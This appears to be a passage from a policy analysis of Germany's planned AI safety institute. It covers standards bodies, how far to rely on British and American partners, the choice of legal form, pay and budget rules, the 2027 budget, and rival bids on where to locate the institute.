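The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets formal standards worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC are its main European counterparts in this field. National standards bodies vote in these organisations, so the German institute would have to work through bodies such as DIN, the German Institute for Standardization. It could send experts to their committees and supply evidence on whether a proposed method gives the same result in different laboratories.

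An ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop, by which time most of today's cyber tasks will be too easy for new models. A formal standard should therefore specify the evaluation procedure but not the tasks, so that these can be replaced as models improve. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a European standard recognised by the Commission is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to be reproducible, but someone still has to work out what that means for an agent that acts differently on every run.

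German supporters of the institute disagree about how large a role it should play in setting standards. Bitkom wants it to contribute actively to ISO standards and shared safety benchmarks, and to join the evaluation work of the British and American institutes and the G7. Fox and Leicht would limit it to technical research on standards, so that it does not duplicate the standards bodies' work. Their limit seems sensible at first, because committee work takes a lot of time and the institute has few experts.

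### National capacity or shared results

Germany could avoid much of this effort by relying on others. UK AISI publicly released its results on Claude Mythos, and German companies used them within weeks. If all 27 EU countries built their own institutes, they would compete for the same few specialists. European institutions may also have more influence with developers, as ENISA's access to Mythos 5 suggests.

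These are good reasons to pool much of the work, but the AI Office cannot fully replace a German institute. Fox and Leicht point out that the Office has no national security mandate and that, as a regulator, it may have more difficulty winning developers' trust.

Relying on partners carries a different risk. Fox and Leicht think it may be wishful to expect the United States or Britain to share critical findings in time, especially findings that mainly concern American or British national interests. They cite a proposal from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, for a US-led coalition on AI that would include Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand but not Germany.

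Even a willing partner may be unable to share what it knows. A developer that gives UK AISI access to an unreleased model can restrict who sees the results. Intelligence services commonly forbid partners from passing their information to a third country without permission. Britain would also have good reason to keep weaknesses in its own power grid secret. And if the US government delays British access to a new model, as it did in September 2026, UK AISI has no results on that model to share.

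The most persuasive argument for national capacity applies even if partners share everything. Fox and Leicht write that foreign institutes need a contact in the German government who can assess their findings and work out what to do. Suppose UK AISI reports that a model took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The German government would need technical staff to judge whether that network resembles one in a Hesse hospital, whether ten attempts are enough to justify a warning, and what the hospital should change.

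This argument supports a competent team but not necessarily one as large as Britain's. Germany could use its partners' results for general questions about a model's abilities, and run its own tests where the answer depends on German systems, the German language or secret information. It would also need enough capacity to repeat some of its partners' tests, because otherwise it could not tell when their results were wrong.

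Specialising in tests of AI models against industrial control equipment would help Germany get more from its partners. German companies make such equipment for factories and utilities in many countries, and UK AISI has only begun to test models against it. If the German institute built a realistic practice plant with this equipment, its partners would have a reason to share their own results.

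## The permanent institute: legal form, pay, budget and location

A team that could build such a practice plant would need an employer, a pay scale and several years of funding. By late October 2026 the government had decided none of these. In July it told parliament that it could not yet give details of the legal structure. The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a news item of 27 October, reports a second answer, in which the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding. This makes it less likely that the July reply meant a plan existed and was waiting for approval.

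Outsiders have therefore supplied most of the ideas. Pralle and colleagues, Bitkom and Kira all favour a federally owned limited company (GmbH). Their case depends heavily on two rules of German budget law, one about salaries and one about unspent money.

### Three possible legal forms

A unit inside an existing authority is the quickest form to create. An internal order is enough, the staff keep their contracts, and the host already has a payroll office, secure rooms and people cleared to read classified files. The nucleus is close to this form but has two hosts. A unit of this kind has no pay rules of its own, however, and competes with the host's other work for money and posts. If the host also enforces the law, as the BSI and the Federal Network Agency do, developers may hesitate to share unreleased models with the unit.

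A new federal authority would be separate from both agencies. It would take longer to set up because Article 87(3) of the German constitution requires a federal statute to create one. But the statute could define the institute's tasks and bar it from regulating, and a later government could not abolish it without parliament's approval. Its employees would normally be paid under the same rules as the rest of the federal service.

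A federally owned GmbH is a company under private law whose only shareholder is the state. German lawyers call this "formal privatisation". The state remains responsible for the task and only the organisation that carries it out changes, so the institute would have no private investors and no need to make a profit. The Federal Budget Code (*Bundeshaushaltsordnung*) generally allows the government to found a company only if it has an important interest in doing so and cannot achieve the purpose better and more economically another way. Supporters of the GmbH therefore have to show that an authority would do the job worse.

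| | Unit inside an authority | New federal authority | Federally owned GmbH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What creates it | An internal order | A federal statute | A cabinet decision and articles of association, plus a statute for special freedoms |
| Pay | Federal pay rules | Federal pay rules, unless the statute makes an exception | Its own contracts, but no better than federal pay without an exception |
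| Separation from enforcement | None, if the host is the BSI or the Federal Network Agency | Yes, if the statute gives it no such powers | Yes |
| How the government controls it | Through the host's chain of command | Through supervision by a ministry | As sole shareholder |
| Access to classified material | Through the host's existing arrangements | The statute can provide for it | Needs new arrangements |

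### SPRIND as the precedent

The model for the GmbH is SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, a company wholly owned by the federal government. SPRIND funds high-risk projects that might lead to radically new technology. Kira recommends copying it. Pralle and colleagues choose it because SPRIND, too, has to hire people and commit money quickly in competition with private firms.

SPRIND's history also shows that the legal form does little by itself. SPRIND had been a GmbH since 2019, but it received its special freedoms on pay and money only through a 2023 statute, the *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (SPRIND Act). Pralle and colleagues write that none of the advantages follow automatically from choosing a GmbH, and that everything depends on the statute, its exemptions and the articles of association.

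The SPRIND Act shows that parliament is willing to relax the rules for a company of this type, but it is much weaker evidence that a company is the right legal form for security work. SPRIND funds other people's projects, while the institute would hold unreleased models and secret findings about German utilities.

### The ban on better pay

Under a German budget rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot*, literally a ban on putting someone in a better position, a body that depends on federal grants may not pay its staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Without the rule, an institute could use taxpayers' money to outbid the ministry that funds it when hiring staff.

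The public-sector collective agreement does not bind a GmbH in the same way as an authority, so a GmbH can write its own employment contracts. But the institute would earn little or nothing and would depend on a federal grant, which comes with a ban on paying staff more than comparable officials. Without an exception, its managers could design their own pay scale only within that limit.

The Finance Ministry can normally allow exceptions for compelling reasons, but this is too slow for the hiring the institute has in mind. For example, a specialist with an offer from an AI company might have to answer it within ten days. In that time, the institute would have to agree terms with the specialist, write a justification, send it to its ministry and wait for the Finance Ministry's decision.

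Section 5 of the SPRIND Act lets the company make this decision itself. The ban still applies, because SPRIND needs compelling reasons to pay more, but it judges whether those reasons exist and can make a binding offer at once. According to Pralle and colleagues, parliament reasoned that negotiations in highly competitive fields have to be quick and end in a firm commitment. Bitkom wants a similar exception for the institute and says this would require a statute.

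### How large the pay gap is

Federal employees with a master's degree are usually in grades E13 to E15 of the collective agreement, which pay roughly €60,000 to €100,000 a year before tax. In a costing printed by the Bundestag, two additional posts at the Federal Network Agency, one for a master's graduate and one a level below, have direct staff costs of €211,000 a year, an average of €105,500. Equipment and overheads bring the total to €362,000.

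AI companies pay much more. In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs in San Francisco with base salaries above $300,000, not counting any shares. Pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment has risen by 45 per cent since 2023, according to a report by the payroll platform Rise that Pralle and colleagues cite. A single industry report is weak evidence for the exact figure, but pay has almost certainly risen.

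Germany does not have to match San Francisco salaries. Bitkom asks only that the institute be able to pay above the collective agreement, and some people will prefer Berlin or a public job. But researchers are more likely to accept losing a third of their income than three quarters of it.

The surprising thing is how little the higher salaries would cost. Assume that the institute hires thirty technical specialists at €250,000 each, including the employer's contributions. Compared with the Federal Network Agency's average of €105,500, that is €144,500 more per person and about €4.3 million more a year in total. This is less than 6 per cent of a budget of €75 million. Even with a hundred such specialists, the extra cost would be about €14.5 million, or 19 per cent. (The true difference would be somewhat smaller, because the institute would hire mainly at the higher of the two levels.)

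The ban is a far greater obstacle to competitive pay than the budget. If the government gave the institute €75 million a year but left the ban in place, the institute could afford almost any researcher but would be allowed to hire very few of them.

An exception might be possible without a company. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether an institute under public law could get comparable freedoms, and parliament could presumably write them into the statute for a new authority. UK AISI is part of a ministry and still pays above the usual civil service scale. The practical argument for the GmbH is that Germany has already done this once, so officials could copy the existing text.

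### Money that survives the end of the year

The rule on unspent money matters because AI developers' release dates don't follow the German budget year. The Bundestag grants money for a calendar year and for stated purposes, and any money an agency hasn't spent by the end of December generally lapses. Agencies therefore have a reason to spend leftover money in December, even on things they don't need.

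The institute might, for example, set aside €4 million for computing and outside specialists to examine a model due in November, and the developer might then postpone the model to February. Under the ordinary rule, the institute would lose that money and have to find the same amount in the new year's budget, where it had planned other work.

Section 15(2) of the Federal Budget Code allows *Selbstbewirtschaftung* (self-administration of funds). If the budget designates money for self-administration, the recipient can carry it into later years and move it between projects, as long as it is spent on the approved purposes. Section 3(2) of the SPRIND Act applies this to 30 per cent of SPRIND's annual federal allocation.

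With an allocation of €75 million a year, the institute could carry up to 30 per cent, or €22.5 million, into the next year. The €4 million for the postponed model would fit within that limit. The ordinary rules would apply to the other €52.5 million. The carry-over would let the institute spend existing money later without increasing its total funding.

The same percentage might be too low at the start. Bitkom's proposal for the first two years averages €50 million a year, of which the institute could carry over €15 million. If hiring went slowly and it spent only €25 million in the first year, it could lose €10 million of the remaining €25 million. A new organisation is more likely to underspend than an established one, so there is a good case for a higher percentage in the first two or three years.

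The pay rule is a stronger argument for a GmbH than self-administration, which an institute with another legal form could also request. The Budget Code does not limit self-administration to companies, and Pralle and colleagues note that the government has extended it to research institutions outside the universities.

### The budget proposals

Pralle and colleagues report that most proposals for the institute's annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million. Bitkom, at the upper end, wants a total of at least €100 million for the first two years, then a long-term guarantee of at least €75 million a year. It says the money has to cover competitive salaries and secure technical infrastructure.

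The two ends of the range are closer than they look, because Bitkom's plan starts more slowly. If it spread the first €100 million evenly, the running totals would be:

| By the end of | €60 million a year | Bitkom's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | €60 million | €50 million |
| Year 2 | €120 million | €100 million |
| Year 3 | €180 million | €175 million |
| Year 4 | €240 million | €250 million |
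| Year 5 | €300 million | €325 million |

The supposedly cheaper proposal would cost more for about the first three and a half years, so the dispute between €60 million and €75 million deserves little attention in 2026. A more pressing question is how quickly the institute can spend money sensibly, and Bitkom has an unusual answer.

Bitkom wants the government to release the money in stages, strictly in line with the institute's success in hiring people with an outstanding technical and scientific reputation. This is a fairly disciplined proposal from a lobby group that wants the institute, since it would protect taxpayers from paying for a well-funded office whose staff cannot do the work.

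This condition could also backfire. A leading researcher deciding whether to move to Berlin will ask how many colleagues she can hire and how much computing power she will have. If that depends on whether other leading researchers accept, they may all wait for each other to decide first. Somebody would also have to judge whose reputation is good enough, and a ministry is poorly placed to do that. The government could avoid most of the problem by guaranteeing the technical director initial funding for perhaps twenty people and their equipment, and attaching the condition only to later funding.

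### What the 2027 budget provides

The 2027 federal budget appears to contain no publicly identified sum for the institute. The cabinet was due to adopt the draft on 6 July 2026, four weeks after the National Security Council's decision, which left little time to work out a new budget item.

The Digital Ministry did well overall. The draft budget gave it its own section for the first time, and its core funding grew by around 6 per cent, according to a press statement by Bitkom (2026). In November the Bundestag's budget committee approved €1.52 billion for the ministry, €72.04 million more than the government had asked for, according to the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026).

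There is no evidence that the €72 million increase is connected to the €75 million that Bitkom wants for the institute, and only three weeks earlier the government had told parliament that it had no concrete plans for long-term funding. The increase still gives a sense of scale, because in one autumn the committee added roughly a year's budget for an institute the size of Britain's to a single ministry's funds. The €75 million would be about 5 per cent of the ministry's budget.

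The BSI gets its money through the Interior Ministry. According to Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), the draft budget would raise spending on the agency's specialist work by €58.4 million to €153.7 million, and spending on computer equipment and software by €50.6 million to €93.9 million. Bitkom sees the first increase as a sign of the BSI's growing list of tasks.

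Some of these €109 million may well pay for testing AI models, since that work needs equipment. But the BSI also has a new cybersecurity law to carry out, and the two budget lines do not show the institute's spending separately. The BSI also shares the Interior Ministry's budget with much larger services. Almost every third euro in that budget is for the Federal Police, according to the title of Hausding's (2026) article on the Bundestag's second reading of it on 26 November, *Fast jeder dritte Euro im Innenetat für die Bundespolizei*.

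In 2027 the institute will therefore probably be funded by whatever the two agencies can spare. That is enough for a small team with borrowed staff, but it makes five-year contracts hard to offer because neither agency has promised to keep paying. The institute's next regular chance to get its own budget line is the 2028 budget, which the cabinet would normally adopt in the summer of 2027. Unless ministers find money during 2027, the permanent institute probably could not begin large-scale hiring before January 2028, about nineteen months after the Council's decision.

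### Objections to a GmbH

Some people are uneasy about moving a state task into a company, with good reason. In an authority, a minister can give orders down a chain of command, and parliament decides on the posts. With a company, parliament would mainly vote on a grant and have less influence over individual jobs and salaries. There is a clear case for scrutinizing a body that advises on national security and sets its own pay more closely than usual.

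Pralle and colleagues answer that company law gives the government enough control. As sole shareholder, it would appoint the managing director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Parliament could also question the government about the company. In a 2017 judgment on the railway company Deutsche Bahn, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the government must in principle answer parliament's questions about companies it owns.

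The right to give instructions deals with accountability fairly well but weakens the institute's independence. The articles of association could limit this right, so that the government decides which subjects the institute works on and how much it spends, while the technical director alone decides what a test report concludes.

Access to classified material is a more awkward problem, and supporters of the GmbH have said less about it. Bitkom wants a statute to open access to such material "in the medium term". Until then, employees of the new company who test whether a model can break into a power grid might not be allowed to read what the intelligence services know about the people trying to do so. BSI staff with the right clearance can already work with secret information, so the move to a company could at first set back the institute's security work.

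The GmbH would also cost more to run, because it would need its own personnel office, accounts, auditors and secure computer systems, which a host authority already has. An institute with €75 million a year could bear these costs, but they would be a serious burden for one with €10 million, so the GmbH makes more sense if the government intends to build something large.

Higher pay at the institute would also draw staff from other federal bodies. If the institute offers €200,000 for work that earns €90,000 at the BSI, some of the BSI's best people will apply. The federal government would then be paying more than twice as much for the same experts, and the agency that defends its networks would have jobs to fill. The ban on better pay exists to prevent this. A limit on recruiting from other federal bodies would reduce the damage, but it would be unfair to the officials affected, and they could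 get around it by spending a year in industry.

Another advantage of the form, according to Pralle and colleagues, is that limited liability in principle caps the risk to the federal budget. This may be less of an advantage for this institute. If somebody stole an unreleased model from its laboratory and the developer lost hundreds of millions of euros, the developer could sue only a company with modest assets. The developer's lawyers would see this before the model was lent and might ask for a federal guarantee, which would put the risk back on the federal budget.

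Bitkom proposes founding the company through a quick cabinet decision and adding the pay exception by statute. If the statute came a year later, the institute would have to recruit its technical director and founding team at ordinary federal pay or with individual permission from the Finance Ministry, even though Bitkom says everything else depends on these people. Without the statute, the GmbH would have the overheads of a company but few of its freedoms. The government would do better to keep the nucleus going until both the company and the statute are ready, and to look for a director in the meantime.

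With the pay exception, a GmbH is probably the best of the three forms for an institute the size of Britain's. Without the exception, a unit in a ministry with no enforcement role would be cheaper, could start sooner, and would reassure developers about as much.

### Berlin and its rivals

The government chose Berlin for the first phase so that the institute would be close to the ministries it advises. Pralle and colleagues cite reports that the two lead ministries and the Chancellery were all involved in the choice. They find the government's reasoning convincing because urgent briefings and classified discussions are easier in person. They also note that the government moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons. Berlin also has one of Germany's largest clusters of AI companies, and recruiting may be easier there.

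Saarbrücken made the most elaborate rival bid. The city has Saarland University, the AI research centre DFKI, the cybersecurity centre CISPA, two Max Planck Institutes, and branch offices of both the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. The Saarland's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, possibly covering the rent for a time, and the opposition CDU in the state parliament also campaigned for the city. Bavaria's government proposed Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag argued for Darmstadt and Dresden. In Bonn, the institute would have been next to the BSI's headquarters.

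Saarbrücken has a strong scientific case, because an institute there could share researchers with CISPA and DFKI without requiring them to move. The offer of rent is worth much less, since rent would be a tiny part of a budget of €60 million or more. The state also presents its bid as part of the region's shift from old industry to technology. Germany has long spread federal institutions around the country for such reasons, but the region's economic shift has little to do with testing AI models.

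The contest may not be over, because the government has announced Berlin only for the first phase. The Saarland's economy minister said he would have preferred a single decision on the whole institute, based strictly on merit, and that his state would try again for the second phase. If the government chooses a GmbH, it will have to settle on a registered seat, because German law requires a company's articles of association to name one. It could still put the seat and the staff who brief ministers in Berlin and open a laboratory in Saarbrücken or Darmstadt. That would suit the researchers already there, but it would again split a small team between two places.
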